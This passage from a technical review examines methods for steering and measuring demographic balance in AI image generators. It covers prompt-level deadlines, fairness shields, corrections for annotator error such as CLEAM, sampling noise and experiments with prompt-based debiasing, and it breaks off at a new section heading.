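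### Deadlines in a stream of requests

An image service usually answers requests one at a time and can't wait for a whole batch. *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes deadlines, which require each demographic group to appear at least once in every so many pictures on a given topic, such as successful business leaders. The method needs only prompts and outputs, so a customer of the service could run it too.

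Each group has a counter that starts at its deadline, measured in pictures. When a request arrives, a language model checks whether it concerns the topic without specifying a group. If so, the program normally sends it on unchanged. It changes the prompt only when another unchanged request could cause a missed deadline, for instance when three groups are still missing and each must appear within the next three pictures. It then chooses one of those groups at random and adds an instruction to show it. A vision model labels the resulting picture. The counter for the group shown returns to its starting value, and the other counters drop by one.

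Cheng and colleagues' worked example has four groups (Asian, Caucasian, African American and Latino), each with a deadline of 50. The model produces 47 Asian business leaders in a row. The counters for the other three groups have then fallen to three, so the program forces one picture of each missing group, and the count begins again. Every deadline is met, even though 94% of the pictures show Asian business leaders.

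With two groups and a common deadline β, a group can make up to 1 − 1/β of the pictures in the long run. A deadline of five therefore permits an 80/20 split, which the doctors had before any steering. A deadline of two makes the shares equal, but only by strict alternation, so anyone who has seen one picture knows the gender in the next.

A stream can also match the target and still miss a deadline. If a fair coin decides each picture, there is a 1 in 32 chance after any picture of a woman that the next five all show men, so the stream will eventually miss a deadline of five pictures. The deadline limits how long a group can be absent, while a target distribution fixes how often it appears and how the pictures relate to each other.

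The proof that the program never misses a deadline assumes that the checks on prompts are always right and that the added instruction always works. Since the program waits until there is no slack before adding the instruction, it can miss a deadline if the instruction fails for a single picture. Starting earlier would leave room for another attempt but would alter more prompts.

Cheng and colleagues first tested the models without enforcement, generating sequences of at least 40 pictures with DALL·E 3, through ChatGPT, and with the Chinese model GLM-4. The shortest gender deadline that the sequences met was about five pictures for successful business leaders, but between 13 and 20 for poor people, because women were much rarer. Because of this difference, they set deadlines separately for each topic.

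The paper gives little evidence that the enforcement itself works. It shows a row of GLM-4 pictures of overweight people, who are almost all white without enforcement and clearly more racially mixed with it, but it reports no rates of success or missed deadlines. It also presents a working version built around the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Combinations of attributes are harder, since ten attributes with two values each have 1,024 combinations. Cheng and colleagues propose checking only that every pair of values appears at least once, such as every gender with every occupation. They asked GLM-4 for 80 pictures of a successful person, each different from the ones before, and looked at demographic group, gender, occupation and build. Fewer than 40% of the possible pairs appeared, and in most sequences hardly any new pairs appeared after the first 25 pictures.

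### Fairness shields

Related work on classifiers, programs that accept or reject people one after another, offers firmer guarantees. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) introduces shields that monitor a classifier's decisions and overrule some of them. At the end of a fixed number of decisions, the shields keep the gap between two groups' acceptance rates within a limit in every run, not just on average.

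The computation of the shield works backwards from the last decision. Final tallies that break the limit get an infinite penalty, and all others get zero. At each earlier tally, the shield either follows or overrules the classifier, whichever has the lower expected penalty. The computation stays manageable because it tracks only the tallies, not the order of the decisions. It uses the classifier's usual rates, but errors in those rates only cause unnecessary interventions and don't affect the guarantee.

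Cano and colleagues tested the shields on classifiers for income, bank marketing, credit and reoffending data. Without a shield, the gap in acceptance rates exceeded the limit in 44% of cases, and the gap among people who deserved acceptance exceeded it in 65%. With a shield, neither gap ever exceeded the limit at the end of the run. With the limit set at ten percentage points, controlling the gap in overall acceptance rates usually lowered accuracy by less than four points, but controlling the gap among deserving people lowered it by more than 50 points on the credit data.

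Guarantees of this kind don't automatically extend to longer periods. Suppose one applicant from group A and 49 from group B apply in one period, and all are rejected. In the next, 49 from A and one from B apply, and all are accepted. The gap in acceptance rates is zero in each period, but the overall rate is 98% for A and 2% for B. Cano and colleagues kept the acceptance gap within the limit in 96% of cases by reusing the same shield in each of ten periods, and in all cases by recomputing the shield from the full history.

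None of these tests involved a generator. A shield can change a rejection to an acceptance without extra computation, but replacing a picture of a man with one of a woman requires requesting a new picture. The request can name the gender, which may fail, or repeat the original prompt until a woman appears.

Shields that keep a share within an allowed range also tend to leave it near the edge of that range. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, simulated a source with a 30% share and an allowed range of 40% to 60%. The older shields held the share near the edge, not in the middle. The newer energy shield intervenes at random, with a probability that rises as the running share moves away from a chosen pivot point.

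The model shows a woman doctor 20% of the time, so to maintain a 50/50 split the shield would have to replace 37.5% of the men even when the running share is exactly on target (20% + 80% × 0.375 = 50%). Those replacements make up 30% of all pictures, which equals the total variation distance between the model's mix and the target mix. If the pivot is set at 50%, the pull is zero at that share and the share settles somewhere between 20% and 50%, so the user has to set the pivot above 50%.

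If every replacement worked at the first attempt, this would take 1.3 calls per picture. Naming a randomly chosen gender in every prompt would take one call, but the shield keeps 70% of the pictures the model makes from the original prompt.

On standard classifier data, the average gap between groups after 500 decisions was 2.6 percentage points with energy shields, 3.6 with the reused older shield and 7.2 with the recomputed one. The recomputed shield intervened about 6 times, compared with 25 for the energy shield, because it let the gap stay close to the limit.

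An energy shield comes closer to a target distribution than a deadline does. As the running share settles, so does the probability of intervening, and each new picture becomes nearly an independent draw at the target share. The proof of convergence assumes a fixed source rate, though the shield can estimate that rate as it runs. If a provider keeps changing the model, Cano and colleagues can guarantee only that the long-run share stays within a band whose width depends on how strongly the shield intervenes.

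## What classifier error and small samples do to the result

If a user's annotator mistakes some men for women, the set can contain more men than women even though its labels are balanced.

### How a balanced set comes out unbalanced

With the 80/20 model, suppose the annotator labels 95% of the men and 90% of the women correctly. For 1,000 pictures of doctors, the labels come out like this:

| | Labelled as men | Labelled as women | Total |
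|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Women | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix. The annotator mislabels only 5% of the men, but there are so many men that 40 of the 220 pictures labelled as women (18%) show men. Only 20 of the 780 pictures labelled as men (2.6%) show women.

A user who returns equal numbers of each label therefore gets ½ × 81.8% + ½ × 2.6% = 42% women, even though an audit with the same annotator would show 50%.

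Classifier errors distort the result more as the wanted category gets rarer. When women make up 2% of a model's surgeons, this annotator labels 67 pictures in 1,000 as women, and 49 of those show men. A set with equal numbers of each label would be about 14% women, but the audit would still report 50%.

Annotator errors affect attribute-specific prompting less, because they distort the measurement but don't change which pictures the user receives. If the prompt "a female doctor" produced a woman every time, this annotator would report a compliance rate of 90%.

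### Adjusting the target

Jiang and colleagues give a correction for selection. It uses the probability that a picture with label j truly belongs to category i:

Cᵢⱼ = πᵢKᵢⱼ / Σₗ πₗKₗⱼ.

Here πᵢ is the true source rate of category i, and Kᵢⱼ is the probability that the annotator gives label j to a picture from category i. The user then looks for a mix of labels, u, that produces the wanted mix of true categories, q, which means solving Cu = q. For the doctors, with u as the share labelled as women, the equation is

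0.818u + 0.026(1 − u) = 0.5,

which gives u ≈ 0.60. So the user runs RDC as before, but draws the list of wanted attributes with 60% women. This takes about 2.7 calls per picture in large batches, compared with 2.3 for an even split of labels.

With the adjusted target, the true categories in a batch behave like fair coin tosses, so the match is exact again. Jiang and colleagues show that the correction also works with the versions of RDC that stop early. In a single run, the mismatch between the true categories and the closest mix that the annotator allows is no larger than the mismatch between the labels and the adjusted target.

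That closest mix may be some way from the target. For the doctors, a set made up entirely of pictures labelled as women contains 82% women, and a set labelled entirely as men contains 3%, so the true share of women must fall between those figures. An even split is therefore possible. For the surgeons, the upper limit is 27%, so to get an even split the user would need a better annotator, or a person to check the pictures labelled as women.

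The correction also has a drawback, because the formula for C uses the source rates, which RDC itself doesn't need. These rates can change with small differences in wording. In one test of Stable Diffusion, "a photo with the face of a person" produced 55% women and "a photo with the face of one person" produced 23%. A user who reused the 60% target from the doctor example on a prompt that already gave an even split would end up with 60% women.

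The user can estimate C by checking a sample of pictures with each label by hand, but has to repeat the check for each new prompt or model. Naming the attribute in the prompt first reduces the problem. If the prompts bring the source close to 50/50, an even split of this annotator's labels contains 52% women without any correction.

### CLEAM: correcting the measured share

The Stable Diffusion figures come from Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, who worked on the related problem of measuring a generator's source rates with an imperfect classifier. Their method, CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement), leaves the pictures and the classifier alone and corrects the measured share. Applied to the doctors, it goes as follows:

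1. Measure the classifier's accuracy for each category on photographs with known labels. Here it is 90% for women and 95% for men.
2. Generate several batches of pictures (Teo and colleagues used 30 batches of 400) and record the share labelled as women in each.
3. Average those shares. For the doctors, the average would be close to 22%.
4. Solve for the true share p. The 22% includes women whom the classifier recognised and men whom it mistook for women, so 0.22 = 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p), and p = (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 20%.
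5. Compute a 95% confidence interval for the average from the variation between batches, and put both ends through the same formula. The result here is about 19% to 21%.

To test the method, the researchers needed generated pictures whose true categories were known. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label about 9,000 faces from each of two generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Four people labelled each picture and the majority decided. They then compared the true share of women with the classifier's raw figure and with CLEAM's estimate:

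| Generator | Classifier | True share of women | Raw measurement | CLEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2 | VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| StyleSwin | ResNet-18 | 65.6% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | CLIP | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

ResNet-18 was about 97% accurate at classifying gender, but its estimate of the share of women was still off by three percentage points. VGG-16, with 86% accuracy, made a generator that produced 64% women look almost balanced. Correcting for classifier error reduced the average error in the gender estimates for StyleGAN2, across four classifiers, from 8.7% of the true share to 0.9%. Recomputing the corrections from the accuracies printed in the paper gives somewhat larger errors in some cases (2.4% for VGG-16, compared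 with the paper's 0.9%), but they are still far smaller than the uncorrected errors.

CLEAM assumes that a classifier makes the same errors on generated pictures as on the photographs used to test it. In these experiments, the accuracies on the two differed by no more than two percentage points. But the test photographs came from the same collection of celebrity portraits used to train the StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin models, so this was a favourable case. Other pictures, such as one of a doctor half turned away in a crowded ward, could be much harder to label.

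Teo and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on earlier papers, some of which reported improvements of 0.3% to 2.4%, smaller than the measurement error. The doubt is fair for the reported levels but weaker for comparisons, because a classifier with the same error rates on two generators shrinks the difference between them but can't reverse it. When they re-measured an earlier method for reducing bias, they found that it lowered the share of women from 73.8% to 69.0%. The uncorrected figures were 72.7% and 68.0%, nearly the same improvement.

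With ResNet-18, on gender and black hair, CLEAM left errors of 0.3% to 1.4%, compared with 2.0% to 4.3% for black-box shift estimation (BBSE). BBSE is meant for label shift, where the mix of categories changes but the pictures within each category look the same as before. Retraining the classifier to allow for the shift didn't help.

Teo and colleagues attribute the gap to the label-shift assumption, but this explanation is hard to accept because CLEAM also assumes that the errors within each category stay the same, and standard BBSE solves the same equation as CLEAM to estimate category shares. The gap probably comes from how they adapted BBSE, since they put its category weights where their own algorithm expects the classifier's accuracies.

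### What has followed CLEAM

Rogan and Gladen published CLEAM's formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It has since appeared in work on language models that grade other models' answers, including *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

CLEAM's interval treats the annotator's error rates as known, which is reasonable after a test on many thousands of photographs. If the user had tested the annotator on only 100 men and 100 women, the estimate of 20% women doctors would have a margin of about four points either way, however many doctors the model generated. The newer *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty and a rule for dividing the hand-labelling between categories.

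A corrected result may no longer support any conclusion once the analysis includes this uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11 percentage points between two experimental conditions. The correction reduced it to 3 points, with an interval from −15 to +20.

The formula also divides by the sum of the two accuracies minus one. For the doctors' annotator that is 0.85, so the division changes little. For an annotator that is right 60% of the time on each category it is 0.2, which makes any noise in the measured share five times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and also considers prediction-powered inference, which avoids the division. In its simplest form, a person labels a random sample of the pictures, and the user takes the person's figure for the sample,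 adds the machine annotator's figure for all the pictures, and subtracts the machine's figure for the sample. If the person finds 24% women in the sample, and the machine finds 27% in the sample and 22% overall, the estimate is 24 + (22 − 27) = 19%. The sample has to come from the pictures being measured, so the user can't reuse it for another model, whereas they could reuse error rates that stay the same.

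Correcting for classifier error can change an audit's result. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) tested whether collections of face pictures had equal shares of men and women, among other things. Of its 135 parity results, 20 were compatible with equal shares when the tests allowed for classifier error, but only 6 were when they didn't.

### How accurate the annotators are

Recent studies find that vision-language models label gender very well. The models' results for race and age are less consistent, and they do worse on less visible attributes. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) compared people's ratings of generated pictures with ratings by two such models. The correlation was 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age. For the remaining categories, it was 0.51 with one model and 0.60 with the other.

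Jiang and colleagues support their use of GPT-5.5 as an annotator by citing a 2024 study by Lu and Zhong, in which a vision-language model agreed with human labels on 79.5% of the attributes of celebrity photographs, or 89.1% after people rechecked the disagreements. This evidence is useful but indirect, since it concerns photographs and an older model. For portraits, Jiang and colleagues also told GPT-5.5 to choose the closest category when a face was ambiguous, so the labels don't show which cases were doubtful. For example, GPT-5.5 labelled as Asian nearly half of the pictures that one generator made from prompts for Hispanic or Latino people, and the labels alone can't show whether the generator or the annotator was wrong.

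Whether a steering method appears to work can depend on which model labels the pictures. Gaintseva and colleagues mainly used CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. By CLIP's labels, their method reduced the imbalance in body types by 31% on the image generator SDXL. GPT-4o, which agreed well with human raters, put the reduction at 62% on the same pictures. For eyeglasses, the two labeling models they compared disagreed even on unsteered pictures. CLIP found glasses on 10% of SDXL's doctors, while BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about pictures, found them on 88%. On another generator, SANA-1.5, the steering improved the average balance according to CLIP but worsened it according to BLIP-VQA. Gaintseva and colleagues attribute the problem to the captions, because "a photo of a person" also fits a person with glasses and CLIP tends to score it higher than the caption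 that mentions them.

The most direct comparison comes from Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, who had ten trained people label 1,000 generated pictures and then measured how often each model gave the right answer:

| Annotator | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100% | 78.9% | 61.5% |
| InternVL | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
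| InternVL, fine-tuned on faces | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

CLIP's 37.9% accuracy on age is barely better than guessing among the three age groups. Training InternVL further on labelled photographs from the FairFace collection removed most of the errors. Even so, 98.6% accuracy on race can leave many wrong labels for a rare group. If a group makes up 2% of the pictures and the errors are spread evenly over the four racial categories, nearly one in five of the pictures labelled as that group would show someone from another group.

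Older face classifiers can also do well on suitable pictures. On a curated set in *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), FairFace got every gender and 92.8% of races right, while DeepFace got 95.7% of genders and 88.4% of races right. Luo and colleagues excluded classifiers of this type because they often confuse the main subject with people in the background.

The corrections above need the classifier's error rate for each group, not just its overall accuracy, and these rates can differ a lot. An attractiveness classifier in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) made errors on 23% of female faces and 9% of male ones, and on 24% of middle-aged faces and 8% of young ones. According to the same study, classifier error is unlikely to explain its main findings on race, because FairFace would have to be mistaking a large proportion of non-White faces for White. That reasoning is sound for a large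 effect, but much smaller errors could undermine a claim that a set of images is within a few points of its target.

The correct label for race isn't always clear. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) trained a classifier to label perceived race and ethnicity in 400 million captioned web images. The classifier reached 87.4% accuracy on examples whose labels several models had agreed on. Two people who labelled a separate sample of 648 images mixed up the same groups that the classifier did. A confusion matrix for perceived race therefore describes how far an annotator agrees with particular people, and a different panel would produce a different matrix.

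### Perceived race or measured skin tone

Nizam and Davis avoid the problem by measuring skin tone. They argue that nobody can reliably judge race from appearance, whereas skin tone is visible in the picture. Their prompts still name races, because labour and census statistics are organised that way. But a race doesn't correspond to one skin tone, so when the target is a racial mix, they can report only that skin tones moved in the expected direction, not how close the mix came to the target.

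Luo and colleagues use racial categories instead of a skin-tone scale. They argue that people perceive race from facial features as well as colour, and that a skin-tone scale would hide differences between, for example, East Asian and South Asian people. They leave out Hispanic and Latino people because, they say, the category covers many appearances and a classifier could identify it only by relying on stereotypes. A user whose target includes that group can't use their categories without changing them.

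Skin tone is the better measure for a user who wants a range of skin tones, but it is a poor substitute for race. If the user wants a racial mix, perceived race, although ambiguous, is closer to what they asked for.

Skin tone is also less objective than it sounds, because the measurement depends on the light. Nizam and Davis use the individual typology angle, which is

arctan((L − 50)/b),

where L is the lightness of the skin in the picture and b is how yellow it is. With L = 65 and b = 18, the angle is 40°, which common cut-offs class as intermediate. If the same face is in slightly dimmer light and L falls to 58, the angle drops to 24°, which counts as tan. Warm light raises b and pushes the angle the same way. So if a model places doctors in bright clinics and janitors in dim corridors, the janitors will seem to have darker skin even if the faces are otherwise alike.

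Researchers could in principle measure a photographed person's skin under a standard lamp. A generated doctor exists only in the picture, so the best available standard is how viewers perceive the skin tone, and viewers make some allowance for lighting. Nizam and Davis repeated their analysis with a second skin-tone scale, the Monk scale, and got consistent results, so the choice of categories made little difference. Dim light could still affect both scales. *INFELM* (2025) uses the shape of the face to classify skin tone more precisely, which may help with shadows across a face but would not by itself distinguish dark skin from dim lighting.

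### Selecting and scoring with one annotator

When the same labels are used to select the pictures and to score the result, the score doesn't measure the annotator's accuracy. Even an annotator that labeled each picture at random would pass. The audit would report 50% women, but the selected doctors would still be 20% women, like the model's unselected output.

In their image experiments, Jiang and colleagues use GPT-5.5's labels both to select images and to score the resulting sets. The mismatches they report are good evidence that the algorithm does what the theory predicts with the labels it receives, but they don't measure how balanced the sets would look to people. They describe the labels as perceived attributes, not as ground truth.

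*DebiasPI* (2025) keeps a count of how many pictures of each group are still needed and reduces it as pictures arrive. It can identify the group in each picture with a separate classifier or with the image generator itself. If the generator labels its own pictures and draws a man when prompted for a woman, it may still label the picture as a woman, which would make the count wrong.

CLEAM can't correct a score of this kind. Its formula turns the selected doctors' 50% into (0.50 − 0.05)/0.85 = 53% women, which is further from the true share of 42%. The formula assumes that the annotator recognises 90% of the women in the set, but selection favoured pictures labelled as women, so 97% of the women in the selected set have the right label.

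A second annotator avoids this as long as its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same error rates as the first, it would report 41% women in the selected set, and CLEAM's formula would correct this to 42%. In practice, two models may well make the same mistakes. *IMPLICIT-Bench* includes a picture made from the prompt "A woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall", which people rated at 0.42 on average. Both vision-language models gave it 4.00, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

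People are a better check, and a fairly small number of well-chosen pictures is enough. Checking 200 randomly chosen pictures from the selected set gives the true share of women with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Checking 100 pictures labelled as women and 100 labelled as men reduces the standard error to about 2.1 points. It also gives the share of women under each label, 82% and 3%, which the user needs to adjust the target.

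### Sampling noise

Even with perfect labels, a small set of pictures can miss its target by chance. For n independent pictures, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share. With 50 pictures and a true share of 50%, the standard error is 7 percentage points. A method that is exactly right will therefore give between 36% and 64% women in about 95% of batches, so one batch with 40% women is no evidence of a fault. This also applies to RDC when the user asks for a fair coin toss per picture.

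Squared-error measures have the additional problem that chance always pushes them up. Take Nizam and Davis's Alignment Error for three skin-tone groups with equal targets. If the true shares are exactly on target, 50 independent pictures still give an average error of

3 × (⅓ × ⅔)/50 ≈ 0.013.

A score of 0.013 from such a sample therefore can't be distinguished from a perfect one, and the difference between scores of 0.010 and 0.015 means very little. With 500 pictures, the average falls to 0.0013. The noise is smaller if the pictures reliably show the requested skin tone and the user fixes the number of prompts for each group, as Nizam and Davis do.

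Averages over many prompts vary much less than results for a single prompt. Luo and colleagues generated eight pictures for each of 47,040 prompts and found that their overall scores hardly changed when they used one picture per prompt. For a single prompt, eight pictures give a standard error of 18 percentage points at an even split, so a user interested only in doctors would learn little from them. The choice of prompts also adds uncertainty. *HoloFair* (2026) accounts for this by resampling both prompts and pictures to compute its confidence intervals, and its ranking of models stayed stable.

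Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, complain that fairness results are rarely comparable between papers, and propose a standard "Fairness Card" that records choices such as the prompts, the metrics and the treatment of refusals. Smith and colleagues find that much of this work lacks a pass mark, and they want one that allows for both sampling noise and labelling errors. Such a rule requires more pictures than many audits use. Measuring a share near 50% to within four percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 600 pictures if every label is correct. With the doctors' annotator and a CLEAM-style correction, it takes about 830, even if the annotator's error rates are known exactly.

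## Experiments that steer images through prompts

Most prompting experiments generate far fewer than 600 images from one prompt. Fifty is common, and some use nine or ten, so results for a single occupation are rough.

The methods differ mainly in where the random choice between groups happens. Some prompts ask for diversity only in general terms, and no random choice is made. A sampling instruction tells the model to choose at random, while attribute-specific prompting makes the choice on the user's computer. Methods that run in a loop base each new prompt on the images generated so far.

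### General appeals

In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) took plain prompts and added sentences that favour equal treatment without naming a group, such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". Their 246 prompts covered gender, skin colour and culture, and they generated nine pictures per prompt with each of three early models. To score gender, they added up the gaps between the numbers of men and women in each occupation and divided by the total number of pictures. A score of 0 means an even split for every occupation, and 1 means a single gender for each. The 80/20 doctors would score 0.6.

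They also tried moral sentences that have nothing to do with gender. With CLIP as the annotator, the scores for occupations were:

| Added to the prompt | minDALL·E | DALL·E-mini | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Anyone can do the job "irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| All genders can do the job | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Honesty is the best policy | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
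| Compassion is the basis of morality | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The "irrespective" sentence improved all three models, but on DALL·E-mini the remark about compassion helped more. Some of this is noise, because nine images from a perfectly fair model would still score 0.27 on average. The appeals could also overcorrect. With one of them, Stable Diffusion produced more women than men as police officers, and DALL·E-mini drew men when the prompt asked for a person wearing makeup. Bansal and colleagues did not present the sentences as an effective way to reduce bias in practice.

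Many newer generators first pass the prompt to a language model, which interprets it under a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, tested appeals on two such generators, with ten pictures per prompt. Their bias score is a version of Fairness Discrepancy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged over gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. For prompts that named only an occupation, they found:

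| Change | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| Fixed fairness instruction in the system prompt | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewritten user prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| New fairness instruction for each prompt (FairPro) | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed instruction made both models slightly worse, and rewriting the user's prompt barely changed anything. One rewrite turned "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which applies "diverse" to the settings and not to the person. FairPro did better. It has the language model identify the stereotypes a prompt is likely to trigger, then write an instruction against them. However, FairPro replaces the system prompt, so people who run an open model themselves can use it, but people with only black-box access can't.

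*IMPLICIT-Bench* tested whether rewriting prompts works better when the rewriter is told which stereotype to avoid. A language model rewrote the prompts for 1,831 scenes to make the pictures less stereotypical. The scenes were chosen because Qwen-Image's pictures of them leaned towards a known stereotype. The score, out of 100, gave a picture credit only if it still showed the original scene, and more credit the less it showed the stereotype. Unmodified prompts scored 27.4. Compared with that baseline, rewriting without further information lowered the score by 0.8 points, giving the rewriter a stereotype retrieved from a database raised it by 2.9, and giving it the stereotype recorded for that scene raised it by 8.6.

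For "A mover helping with relocation", the uninformed rewriter added work clothes, while the informed one added "regardless of gender". Retrieval found the right stereotype for only 40% of the scenes, which explains most of the difference between the gains of 2.9 and 8.6. Even the larger gain is uncertain, because the same model wrote the rewrites and scored the pictures. A different model's scores for 297 of the scenes showed less stereotyping but no significant gain in the combined score.

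*KG-FairDiff* (2026) retrieves facts about stereotypes and cultures from a hand-collected set of about 1,200. GPT-4o uses these facts to rewrite the prompt, scores its own rewrite for bias and inclusiveness, and tries up to five times to reach a pass mark. The method doesn't check the generated images, and nobody has yet shown that GPT-4o's scores predict how balanced those images will be.

The loop also ends with a single prompt, and in the paper's illustration that prompt contains the words "male" and "middle-aged", which the user hadn't asked for. Prompts like this can improve the mix across many occupations and still produce ten men for this one. The results for race on Stable Diffusion fit this pattern. The imbalance across all 100 prompts fell by 0.140, but the average imbalance within a prompt fell by only 0.037. For gender, both fell by about 0.08. Some results got worse on two other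 generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Asking the model to make the draw

Jiang and colleagues tested a sampling instruction on professional headshots of people working in medicine or healthcare. Their target gave equal shares to 16 combinations of two genders, two ages and four racial or ethnic groups. They generated 1,000 pictures with each type of prompt, and GPT-5.5 assigned every picture to one of the combinations. The results for the generator HiDream-O1-Image were:

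| Prompt | Combinations seen | Who appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3 of 16 | Young White, Black and Hispanic women |
| Sampling instruction | 5 of 16 | Young Black and Hispanic women; old Black, Asian and Hispanic women |
| Attribute-specific | 16 of 16 | Everyone in the target |

The sampling instruction listed the genders, ages and racial groups, told the model to choose one of the 16 combinations uniformly at random, and added that all should be equally likely across separate generations. Yet none of the 1,000 pictures showed a man or a White woman. In all, eleven combinations were missing. They should have made up 11/16 of the pictures, so the total variation distance from the target was at least 0.69. For the neutral prompt, it was at least 0.81. Selecting pictures from either pool can't produce the target mix because so many combinations are missing.

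This is probably because the model has no built-in way to choose at random. Every call sends the same text, and only the random starting noise differs. The noise changes the face, but ordinary training doesn't teach a generator to use it to choose fairly among categories in a sentence. The model is even less able to act on the remark about separate generations, since each call starts without any record of the others.

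A system that makes choices in text before generating an image can do better. *DebiasPI* asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 to illustrate 200 invented headlines about career success, such as a janitor who becomes a school superintendent. When the prompt didn't mention gender, all but three of the pictures showed men. The share showing men fell to 71% when the prompt offered a choice of male or female, and to 56% when it asked for 50% of each. With 200 pictures, 56% is compatible with an equal chance of either gender.

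However, the conditions were easier than for HiDream. DALL·E 3 output its chosen attribute as text with each picture and handled five headlines per request, so its earlier choices could probably influence later ones. It also had only two options. When the prompt asked for equal shares of nine racial groups, the mix became more even, but Indigenous people, Southeast Asians, and Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders remained underrepresented.

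Mentioning one attribute in a prompt can also shift another. When the prompt asked for balance in race but not gender, the images generated from the headlines showed 52% men. Users can't count on this side effect, though, because Park and colleagues found that adding one attribute to a prompt made the others less varied on average. For example, "a female civil engineer" often came out as a white woman with blonde hair. A user who cares about both gender and race should therefore draw a value for each and name both in the prompt.

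### Drawing first and naming the result

In the headshot test, the attribute-specific prompts differed from the neutral prompt only in their description of the person, such as "a young Asian woman". With these prompts, HiDream produced all 16 combinations, and GPT-5.5's label matched the request in 97.4% of the pictures.

Nearly all the failures concerned race, and most involved Hispanic or Latino people. When prompts asked for this group, GPT-5.5 labelled 46.9% of Flux-2-dev's pictures as Asian, compared with 22.4% of Qwen-Image-2512's and 12.7% of HiDream's. If a quarter of the prompts given to Flux ask for each group and the other requests succeed, this error alone means that about 37% of the pictures are labelled Asian and at most 13% Hispanic/Latino, instead of 25% each.

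HiDream's two figures are not quite consistent. If a quarter of the 1,000 prompts asked for Hispanic or Latino people, a 12.7% failure rate for those prompts would mean about 32 failures, but a 97.4% compliance rate means only 26 across all the prompts. Either the draw included unusually few Hispanic prompts or one of the figures is slightly off.

The generator may be at fault, because GPT-5.5 annotated with the same instructions throughout but gave very different results for the three models. If GPT-5.5 confused the two groups at a fixed rate, the figures would be similar, so Flux's pictures must differ in some way from HiDream's.

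But they may differ only in being harder to classify. "Hispanic or Latino" covers people of European, African, Indigenous American and Asian ancestry, and the annotator had only four labels. If a generator often drew people who look Indigenous American, it would be following the prompt reasonably, but an annotator could still choose "Asian" as the closest label. Separating the two explanations would require people who don't know the prompts to label the same pictures, with "unsure" as an option.

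Some evidence from hand labelling comes from Clemmer, Ding and Feng, in *PreciseDebias*, who generated several thousand pictures with Stable Diffusion from prompts that named an ethnicity. The researchers checked the pictures themselves:

| Ethnicity in the prompt | Pictures | Matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2,974 | 98.2% |
| Black | 595 | 99.2% |
| Asian | 280 | 100% |
| Hispanic | 638 | 92% |

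The overall rate was 97.6%, and the rate for gender was 99.9%. Prompts for Hispanic people again failed most often, so the difficulty isn't limited to GPT-5.5. But about 8% of them failed, far below the rate for Flux.

Clemmer and colleagues developed their method to automate both the draw and the wording. Inserting a word by rule easily goes wrong. A program that looks for racial terms may match "white" in "a construction worker stands next to a white truck" and treat the prompt as already specifying a race. Another program turned "Jim from accounting" into "Hispanic Jim from accounting".

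They therefore trained a language model, LLaMA-7B, to do the rewriting. GPT-3 first wrote prompts that mentioned an ethnicity, and the researchers deleted the ethnic terms to get matching pairs of generic and specific prompts, 560 prompts in all. They trained the model to turn the generic version into the specific one. Then they counted how often it added each group and compared the results with target rates, which for nurses came from US labour statistics, in which 12.6% are Black. They trained it further on the groups that fell short, with larger adjustments for larger shortfalls. After about ten rounds, its rewrites were close to the target.

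The method treats the image generator as a black box, but the user needs the language model's weights and the hardware to train it (the researchers used four 32-gigabyte graphics cards). Each new target also requires more training. A simpler design would choose the demographic group with a random number generator and use an ordinary language model only to fit the word for that group into the prompt. This design would match the target rates exactly, and the user could change them immediately.

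The draw also has to happen separately for every picture. When *KG-FairDiff* reran PreciseDebias on Stable Diffusion, the gender imbalance over the whole set of prompts fell by 0.03, while the average imbalance within a prompt rose by 0.24. One would expect this pattern if the language model rewrote each prompt once and all ten pictures came from that rewrite.

### When the request contradicts the default

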